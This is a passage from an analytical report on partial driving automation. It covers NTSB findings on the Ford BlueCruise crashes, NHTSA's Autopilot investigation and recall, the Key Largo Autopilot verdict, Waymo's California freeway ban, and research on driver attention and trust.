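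So on a fast road at night, only the driver could be relied on to avoid a stopped car. Ford's owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention that it would not respond to stationary vehicles above a certain speed. Ford had neither enforced this limit nor clearly declared it, whereas Tesla had at least declared its limit on road type.

### The conditions that Ford left open

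| Condition | What the 2022 Mach-E's software did | Situation in the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Confined hands-free mode to Blue Zone roads; did not restrict hands-required mode | Both cars were on Blue Zone roads |
| Top speed | Capped hands-free mode at 80 mph and hands-required mode at 113 mph | 74.7 mph and about 72 mph |
| Posted speed limit | Offered optional speed assistance, with a margin of up to 20 mph over the limit | About 5 mph over in San Antonio; about 27 mph over in Philadelphia |
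| Work zones | Ran as usual unless lanes closed or became too narrow | Philadelphia only; the lanes were wide enough |
| Emergency braking | Switched it on at every start, but let the driver switch it off while using BlueCruise | On in both cars, but did not brake |
| Driver's attention | Issued an alert after five seconds of continuous looking away | The software classed both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds |

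Speed assistance matters most for the Philadelphia crash. It uses speed signs and the car's map to hold the cruise speed to the posted limit plus a margin the driver chooses, up to 20 mph. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it. The car didn't record whether it was on, but the NTSB inferred that it was off because the car was going 72 mph where the limit was 45. Even if it had been on, the largest margin would have allowed 65 mph, which is about the speed at which the cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. The NTSB thought the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. It listed Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing factor in this crash.

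The car had the newest map available, but it still gave the speed limit in the work zone as 55 mph. The NTSB thought the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs. Ford did not restrict hands-free mode for construction alone, and the 11-foot lanes, a foot narrower than standard, still met its criteria. Even if Ford had barred hands-free mode from work zones, the driver could have continued at the same speed in hands-required mode. That mode checks for force on the steering wheel, and she appears to have been resting her forearms on it.

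The 113 mph cap is enforced, but the NTSB called it "clearly excessive" because current emergency braking can't handle speeds close to that. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes will only have to activate, with no required reduction in speed.

Even late braking can greatly reduce the risk of injury. In an NTSB example, a car traveling at 74 mph starts braking hard 146 feet from a stopped vehicle and hits it at about 39 mph. The braking lowers the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

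### How the camera judged attention

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. This is a more direct measure than the steering-wheel torque that Autopilot relied on, and the NTSB regarded it as an improvement. A driver who looks away for five continuous seconds gets an alert. If the driver doesn't look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer.

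In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent four of the five seconds looking away without triggering an alert. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, and the timer would never run out even though he spent 96% of the time not watching the road. At 75 mph, the car would cover about 530 feet during each 4.8-second look away.

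The same driver had received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He presumably looked up each time, since that clears the alert, and later went back to the screen. The Williston driver had responded to Autopilot's steering-wheel alerts in much the same way.

The European safety programme Euro NCAP has stricter rules for its top ratings. It expects a warning after a driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. A cumulative rule might well have triggered a warning, although the data don't show whether he looked at the road for two full seconds at some point, which would have reset the count.

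The Philadelphia driver got an alert 26 seconds before impact, but according to the camera data, she was looking straight ahead for the last five seconds. A still image from two seconds before the crash shows her left hand around a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. To find out how the software would treat a phone there, investigators put a test driver in a parked Mach-E and reproduced the position in the image. The software classified his gaze as on the windshield when he looked at a phone, held either upright or sideways, but as on the instruments when he looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone in the way.

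The camera sits below the top of the wheel and faces the driver, so it can't capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The test used only one driver in a parked car, but that is enough to show that the blind spot exists.

### One enforced limit among several

Road type is only one bound on an operating domain. If $D_1$ is the set of conditions with an approved road type, and $D_2, \dots, D_n$ are the sets that satisfy the other bounds, the declared domain is

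$$D = D_1 \cap D_2 \cap \dots \cap D_n.$$

Suppose the software enforces only $D_1$. The conditions in which the system will run, $E$, then lie inside $D_1$, and the remaining gap is

$$E \setminus D = (E \setminus D_2) \cup \dots \cup (E \setminus D_n).$$

Ford's geofence removed crossing traffic as a hazard for drivers in hands-free mode. It did not stop drivers from speeding through a work zone or looking at a phone, because the limits on speed and driver attention are separate from the limit on which roads the system can be used on.

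This formula misses a different problem with the speed cap. Let $C$ be the conditions in which the car would respond to a hazard without the driver's help. When the hazard was a stopped car at night, $C$ extended to roughly 62 to 65 mph at best, but Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. A car at 72 mph was under Ford's cap but outside $C$. Perfect enforcement of the cap would not have helped in either crash, because Ford had set it above what the system could handle.

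A Level 2 system is supposed to run outside $C$ because the driver covers what the car can't do, and Ford could defend BlueCruise on that basis. But this depends on the driver paying attention, and Ford's monitoring let attention lapse, as these two crashes illustrate. A lower speed cap would also have drawbacks. If hands-free mode stopped at 60 mph, drivers on a 70 mph interstate would either drive slower than the traffic around them or switch to hands-required mode, where the same cruise control would still not respond to stopped cars at higher speeds. The NTSB did not propose a specific cap.

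### Comparing the Ford and Tesla crashes

These two crashes don't show that restricting roads fails. The NTSB chose which crashes to investigate, and neither could have been a hands-free crash on an ordinary highway, because the software doesn't allow hands-free driving there. They also don't show that Ford's approach was safer than Tesla's. The Fords were 2022 models with driver-facing cameras, while the Tesla crashes happened between 2016 and 2019, in cars that monitored attention through steering-wheel torque. The NTSB had no figures for miles driven in either BlueCruise mode, so there is no crash rate to compare.

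Raw crash counts are a poor basis for comparing Tesla's and Ford's systems. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the incident. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Much of that difference may come from how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its cases from data that the cars transmitted. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

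NHTSA's defect investigation provides better evidence that the trouble with stopped vehicles went beyond two nighttime crashes. NHTSA found four more frontal collisions in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other Fords with a hands-on Level 2 system. NHTSA also found a pattern of complaints from drivers who had to brake hard because the cruise control did not slow for traffic ahead. In January 2025 it moved the case, which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es, to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis.

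### The 2026 recommendations and Ford's response

In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) issued six new recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days:

- **Ford** should change its driver monitoring in new vehicles to detect accumulated short distractions, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and to time its alerts so that drivers look away for as little time as possible (H-26-5). It should also require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise use, and set speed margins that suit the system's abilities and the complexity of the road and traffic (H-26-6).
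- **NHTSA** should require Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes (H-26-2), record data on the automation (H-26-3), and have driver monitoring that meets the same demands as those on Ford (H-26-4).
- **The Department of Transportation** should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle (H-26-1).

For Ford, these would mean that drivers could no longer use BlueCruise with the braking system switched off, and would tighten the speed margins. The NTSB did not ask Ford to extend the road restriction to hands-required mode. It also did not ask for a ban on hands-free driving in work zones, although it had listed that use among Ford's deficiencies.

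The board also closed H-17-40, its 2017 request that manufacturers report miles driven with automation on, and classified it as "unacceptable action/superseded". Its replacement, H-26-3, covers what a car should record about system use, alerts and faults, but not mileage. Full compliance would improve the evidence about individual crashes but would not show how often they happen per mile driven.

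In a statement that ArcaMax published, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". The NTSB did not attribute either crash to a broken part, but it did criticize the design. The cruise control did not respond to the stopped cars because Ford had programmed it that way.

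Mast also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". In San Antonio, the driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking, and police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. According to CBT News, the board concluded that both crashes would have happened even with an updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA told the journalist Shepardson that it had three BlueCruise investigations pending and would review the recommendations.

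### Waymo and the construction closures

Waymo's robotaxis can miss a boundary even though they have no human driver to ignore a manual or look at a phone. On 5 November 2026, three of them "entered an active construction closure" on US-101 in California, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents of this kind and a video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them.

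On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then stopped it across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Software can enforce a boundary only where it detects one. A map can reliably mark a freeway, which stays where it is, but a construction closure may appear overnight, and the car has to work out from cones, signs and parked trucks that the lane ahead is closed. California responded by keeping the cars off freeways altogether, a much cruder limit that software can enforce with a map. This keeps them out of freeway closures but also prevents every freeway trip they could have made safely.

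## Fleet-wide defect investigation, recall and court rulings on Autopilot

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in 2017 without finding a defect. In April 2024 it closed a second, much larger investigation, and concluded in its *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) that the design had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death on a rural road outside the operating domain given in the owner's manual. The official view of driver attention had changed greatly, but nobody had made Tesla restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

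### The second investigation

NHTSA opened the new investigation on 13 August 2021, according to Teslarati, after several Teslas crashed at emergency scenes. On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It collected data from Tesla and other makers of Level 2 systems, tested cars, and compared where each system runs and how it keeps the driver engaged. It also reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on at or shortly before impact.

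The evidence on these crashes was uneven. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA describes a detailed review of 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, based on onboard video, data recorders and vehicle logs. A supplementary review of 510 crashes from the following year relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, and Tesla supplied video and logs for only some of those crashes.

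NHTSA set aside 489 of the crashes and kept 467:

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control kept running | 111 | 0 |
| **Kept** | **467** | **13** |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
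| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Car was running a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Set aside** | **489** | **16** |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA says "at least 13", and the true number could be higher because it could not classify four other fatal crashes. NHTSA also set aside crashes in which another vehicle was at fault, which may have removed some that an attentive Tesla driver would have avoided. At Williston and Delray Beach, after all, a truck driver had failed to yield.

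The 211 frontal crashes provide the best evidence about driver attention. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was at least ten seconds. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

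These drivers had passed Autopilot's engagement checks, so NHTSA reached the same conclusion as the NTSB had after Williston, but based on far more crashes.

A sample of crashes naturally contains many drivers who failed to react, so these percentages don't show how often Autopilot users in general stop paying attention, or whether drivers are less attentive with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA also based its case for a defect on the comparison with other manufacturers. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would run in a wide range of conditions. Autopilot also resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves.

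### Crashes outside the declared domain

NHTSA did not publish a count of crashes by road type, so it is impossible to tell from these documents how many of the 467 crashes happened away from limited-access highways. The title of its table on hazard visibility includes the words "vs Roadway", but the table has only totals.

NHTSA described one such crash, which happened in July 2023 on a rural highway with cross traffic near Warrenton, Virginia. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and someone died. NHTSA said an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it. The crash was very similar to the one in Williston, which happened seven years and many software updates earlier.

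The data on slippery roads are more informative. Of the crashes NHTSA kept, 145 (31%) happened on slippery roads, where it described Autopilot use as outside Tesla's recommendations. At least that share therefore happened outside the declared domain, because of the road surface rather than the type of road. A restriction based on maps would not have blocked Autopilot in those cases.

As with the NTSB's four crashes, calculating a crash rate from this share would require knowing the share of miles driven in those conditions. Even a high rate would not show how much Autopilot contributed, because cars driven by hand also crash more on slippery roads.

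### What the recall changed

NHTSA began discussing its findings with Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covers 2,031,220 cars and has the official subject "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". Tesla accepted in the filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's findings (Electrek, 2024), so the recall should not be read as a full admission.

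The remedy was a software update. NHTSA lists its five parts in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter it later sent to Tesla:

| Problem | Change | Did it restrict where Autopilot runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer had switched off | An optional setting in which steering by hand switches off cruise control as well | No |
| Drivers could switch on Autopilot off-highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls, such as stop signs, off-highway | No |
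| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on | Closer monitoring just after it is switched on | No |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | No, except that a suspended driver cannot use it anywhere |
| Alerts were hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | No |

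The second row is the most revealing because Tesla addressed use off the highway, one of the problems the recall was meant to fix, by demanding more attention from drivers. The recall notice, as quoted by Teslarati, included "additional checks" on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. A driver who passed those checks could use Autosteer on a city street indefinitely.

In the earlier formula for expected harm, Tesla tried to lower $h_G$, the rate of harm outside the domain, and left $g$, the share of use there, mostly unchanged. Suspensions reduce $g$ a little, but they stop a driver from using Autopilot everywhere, including on freeways. Lowering $h_G$ could still be a good remedy if the attention checks work, because NHTSA had criticised the mismatch between weak checks and permissive operation, and a manufacturer can correct that by either strengthening the checks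 or restricting operation.

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the remedy by the end of 2025. Tesla could have used the same method to restrict Autopilot to certain roads, and its software already distinguished between classes of road.

### The query into the remedy

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate, which it had several reasons to doubt. The *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) lists use "in environments the system is not designed for" among the matters to evaluate.

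First, cars with the remedy installed had been in 20 crashes: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip, and five in which the driver had accidentally overridden Autosteer. NHTSA recorded no deaths or injuries in them. These crashes show that the problems persisted, but not how often. The supplementary review had found 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or roughly 17 a month, compared with fewer than five a month between the recall and the query. This apparently large improvement is uncertain because the later count was preliminary, included only cars that had already received the update, and came without any figure for miles driven.

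NHTSA's test centre also compared cars before and after the update, with the cabin camera covered in the updated ones. It found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests the stricter monitoring depended heavily on the camera, though these tests were preliminary too.

The setting meant to prevent confusion over Autosteer was off by default in cars that received the recall update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new monitoring after releasing it, and had issued other updates, including one to reduce hydroplaning crashes, without making them part of the recall. Later updates can change a limit enforced by software, so NHTSA has to check more than whether a car received the original fix.

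On 6 May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven with and without Autopilot for every month since January 2021. For the period after the recall date, it asked for weekly figures that separated cars with the remedy from those without. It also asked for the number of warnings, suspensions and forced shut-offs. These data would allow a proper before-and-after comparison, but not a crash rate for each type of road, because NHTSA asked for the miles by model, hardware version and date.

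It is unclear whether the query was still open in late 2026. Federal crash records give the public little help in judging the remedy. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on, and raised the problem of redactions in the federal records.

### Tesla's crash rates

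Tesla has long argued that Autopilot makes driving safer. Its published figures show many more miles driven per crash with Autopilot in use than without it. If the comparison were fair, it would be a strong argument against restricting Autopilot, because drivers would be pushed back to a more dangerous way of driving.

Tesla's crash rates usually include only crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Comparing Tesla's rates with a national rate for all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look about 5.6 times as safe, even if they were no safer. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car needs a phone signal and an undamaged antenna to report one.

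Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids the difference in definitions, but not the difference in roads. Drivers use Autopilot disproportionately on freeways, where crashes per mile are rarer for everyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that the crash rate is 0.25 per million miles on freeways and 1 per million on other roads, and that Autopilot has no effect on either. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles are on freeways, the overall rates are

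$$0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.325$$

$$0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.775$$

crashes per million miles. Autopilot then appears 2.4 times as safe without preventing a single crash. Differences between drivers can distort the figures further. People may switch Autopilot off when the weather or traffic gets difficult, so that the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

None of this shows that Autopilot is more dangerous than driving by hand. Showing that would require comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot for similar cars on the same class of road in similar conditions, separately for roads inside and outside the declared domain. Tesla is in the best position to do this. NHTSA said it had relied on the circumstances of the crashes, including whether an attentive driver could have avoided them, and did not claim to know the true rate.

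### The Key Largo crash

The most direct legal test of Autopilot's road limit came from a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Card Sound Road near Key Largo, Florida, an undivided, mostly unlit two-lane road that ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. His car went through the intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

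Card Sound Road was outside the operating domain described in Tesla's manual, which McGee had never read. Tesla's software treated the road as off-highway and capped the cruise speed at 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake.

An attentive driver would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not apply the emergency brakes.

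In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was inattentive. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on the day of the crash.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that it should have prevented Autopilot from running outside its domain and monitored drivers better. Tesla replied that its design matched the state of the art in 2019. It also repeated what it had told the NTSB, that the driver chooses the road, and said the plaintiffs were calling Autopilot defective for not stopping irresponsible drivers. The plaintiffs cited Cadillac's Super Cruise, which already used geofencing, and the NTSB's 2017 recommendation.

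### Foreseeable misuse

Judge Beth Bloom set out the law in June 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Florida has two tests for a defective design:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.
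- Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

Both tests depend on what the manufacturer could foresee. A manufacturer may be liable for a use its manual forbids if it could have expected people to use the product that way anyway. But manufacturers don't have to choose the safest possible design or insure the public against every accident.

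Bloom also considered whether Tesla's warnings were adequate. She found that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings because, unlike the manual, they did not mention the danger of ignoring them. Normally, a driver who never read a warning can't blame a crash on its wording. But a warning can also be inadequate because of where the manufacturer put it, and the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings said Tesla's electronic manual was difficult to access on the touchscreen. Bloom left the jury to decide whether the manual's warnings were inadequate for that reason.

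Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that a road restriction would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, and he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that a defect had more likely than not been a substantial factor in the crash, which was all the law required.

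She rejected two other claims, one because there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the other because the victims could not sue over negligent statements about Autopilot that they themselves had never relied on.

Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, mainly because Tesla had refused to geofence Autopilot despite the NTSB's warning and despite evidence that it could. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had ruled against punitive damages in a suit over the Delray Beach crash, finding that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom said the earlier case had lacked comparable evidence of what Tesla knew and what other manufacturers had achieved.

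### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled.

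Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets the verdict as support for both main theories, the lack of a road restriction and the weak monitoring of drivers. That is plausible, but the verdict doesn't show how much weight the jury gave to each theory. The jury also heard suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, which could have influenced the punitive award.

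Tesla asked for judgment in its favour or a new trial, arguing in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the crash. It also objected to the jury hearing about the crash data, other accidents and statements by Elon Musk. As a fallback, Tesla argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the $200 million to about $128 million. Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

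The case is pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). In July 2026 the Chamber and its allies filed a brief opposing what they called a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". This is a serious objection to the geofencing theory, because few manufacturers restricted their Level 2 systems by road in 2019. But if following industry practice were always a defence, no manufacturer would be liable for omitting a safeguard until its competitors had adopted it.

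The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishment makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-times cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court could reduce the punitive award without ruling on operating domains. Even if it upholds the whole verdict, Tesla will have to pay damages but not change where Autopilot runs.

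### The name "Autopilot"

NHTSA had also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control, while other manufacturers used words like "assist" or "team". In May 2025, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, found the name misleading and allowed a misrepresentation claim to proceed over a crash in which a Model S hit a fire truck on Interstate 680. Tesla settled that case before trial, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

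California's Department of Motor Vehicles pursued a separate case under its power to license manufacturers and dealers. In December 2025 it ruled that Tesla's use of the term "Autopilot" was deceptive, but gave the company time to comply before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the term to market cars in the state, and in February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licence.

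There is less evidence on how the name affects drivers. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. In the Key Largo case, Cummings acknowledged that she had no empirical data showing the name confused users. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job, but he also believed it would stop for a parked vehicle if he failed to. A more modest name might have corrected that belief, but he could still have switched on Autosteer on Card Sound Road.

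## Studies of how drivers respond to written limits and warnings

Some drivers use a system outside its declared limits because they don't know the limits, while others do so knowingly. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, had never read Tesla's manual. Better instructions might have informed him. The Mountain View driver already knew where Autopilot went wrong and still wasn't watching the road there, so better instructions would have told him little he didn't know.

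The NTSB's reports don't settle which problem is more common. The NTSB concluded that the driver in the Williston crash either did not know of Tesla's guidance or did not heed it. In 2026, it said the Culver City, Delray Beach and Mountain View cases showed that drivers are susceptible to overreliance and complacency. The two statements are compatible, because complacency is about how closely someone supervises the automation, and a driver who knows the manual well can still be complacent.

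Experiments and field trials can get further, because researchers can explain the limits to drivers first and then see what they do.

### What owners feel comfortable doing

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 US owners who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. They conducted the survey by phone and online in 2021. They asked owners whether they ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road and, if so, under what conditions. The first row below gives the published shares. The other rows are approximate shares of all owners of each system, calculated from the published figures.

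| Comfortable not watching the road | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any conditions | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| On limited-access highways in free-flowing traffic | 50% | 9% | 32% |
| On major roads with traffic lights, in free-flowing traffic | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| On low-speed local roads | 12% | 3% | 18% |
| In bad weather | 3% | 2% | 5% |

All three systems require the driver to watch the road, so every figure in the table measures drivers' willingness to break that rule. About one in five Autopilot owners was also comfortable breaking it on roads with traffic lights, where Tesla's manual ruled out any use of Autosteer.

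Super Cruise had the highest share of owners who were comfortable not watching, even though General Motors restricts it to mapped roads and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. A road restriction apparently doesn't correct owners' belief that the car can drive itself, though it limits where they can act on it. Some Super Cruise owners named local roads, where the geofence should have prevented them from using the system. They may have been imagining the situation or misreading the question, so the other answers may also be unreliable.

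The names of the systems don't explain the ranking well either. "Super Cruise" sounds less like self-driving than "Autopilot" does, yet more of its owners were comfortable looking away. But the groups differed in other ways. Super Cruise owners were older, and 90% of them answered by phone, compared with 33% of Tesla owners. The survey also excluded people who never or almost never used their system, so the results don't cover owners who gave up on a system because they distrusted it.

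Only 2% to 3% of drivers in each group thought it was safe to text while driving unassisted. With the system on, 60% of Super Cruise users, 32% of Autopilot users and 14% of ProPILOT Assist users thought it was safe. Many of these owners evidently knew that texting at the wheel is dangerous but thought the automation made it safe. They would learn nothing new from a general warning about distraction and would need to know which hazards their car can miss.

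### How much driving happens on unsuitable roads

Owners may feel comfortable using a system on a type of road without often using it there, and the survey did not measure how many miles they drove on each type. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded the survey, has also published data on use by road type. *Is automation used where it's intended?* reports that drivers of a Volvo S90 used the car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, for 11% of their freeway miles before a software update and 20% after it.

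To get from such figures to $g$, the share of a system's miles that fall outside its domain, one also needs the rate of use on other roads. Let $f$ be the share of all driving that happens on freeways, $a$ the share of freeway miles with the system on, and $b$ the same share on other roads. If road type is the only limit that matters,

$$g = \frac{(1-f)\,b}{f\,a + (1-f)\,b}.$$

Limited-access roads carry about a third of US miles. Suppose drivers use the system for 20% of their miles on those roads, the figure for the updated Volvo. If they also used it for just 2% of their miles elsewhere, 17% of its use would be outside the domain. At 10%, half of it would be. Even occasional use on other roads makes up a sizable share of the total because most driving happens there.

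Many studies of attention can't show how drivers behave outside a system's road limit, because they exclude those roads. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed only limited-access roads, although Volvo did not geofence Pilot Assist. Its results show how drivers behave inside the road limit, where the system works best.

### Why attention fades

Once the car steers itself, the driver can go minutes with nothing to do but watch. People are poor at staying vigilant in that role even for short periods, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a study of how people assign blame. Some pick up a phone. Others keep facing forward but may not notice their minds wandering. If the automation then fails, they may not have enough time to work out what is happening.

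Uneventful use makes this worse by building trust. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system makes a mistake needing the driver's help once every 10,000 miles, at random. A driver who covers 870 miles with it in a month will see no mistakes at all with probability

$$e^{-870/10{,}000} \approx 0.92.$$

So 92% of such drivers would finish the month with a clean record. To them, this system would look the same as one that fails every million miles. They have some reason to trust it, since all their evidence so far is good, but they have far too little evidence to judge how often a rare failure happens. A trip outside the declared domain can build trust in the same way, because a highway with driveways feels like a freeway as long as no truck pulls out.

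Drivers who trust automation more seem to supervise it less closely. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos, while those with low trust scanned the driving scene more often and reported a higher workload.

Reagan and colleagues looked for changes in driver distraction over time. They lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each, and coded video for visual-manual distraction, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, which split the drivers into three groups.

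| Group | Software | Emphasis of the training | Distracted while driving manually, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 → 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Original | Limits of the system | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | After an update that kept the steering on more continuously | Limits of the system | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
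| C (9 drivers) | After a further update that strengthened the hands-on alerts | Benefits of the system | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

The results for Groups A and B fit the trust explanation. Both groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted with it by the end. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

The amounts of driving are very small, though. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use by ten people. Roughly nine of those minutes involved distraction, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. Group A's rise in overall distraction was not statistically significant. Group C has much more data, so its finding of about twice as much distraction with Pilot Assist as without is more reliable, but it provides little evidence about whether trust grew over the month.

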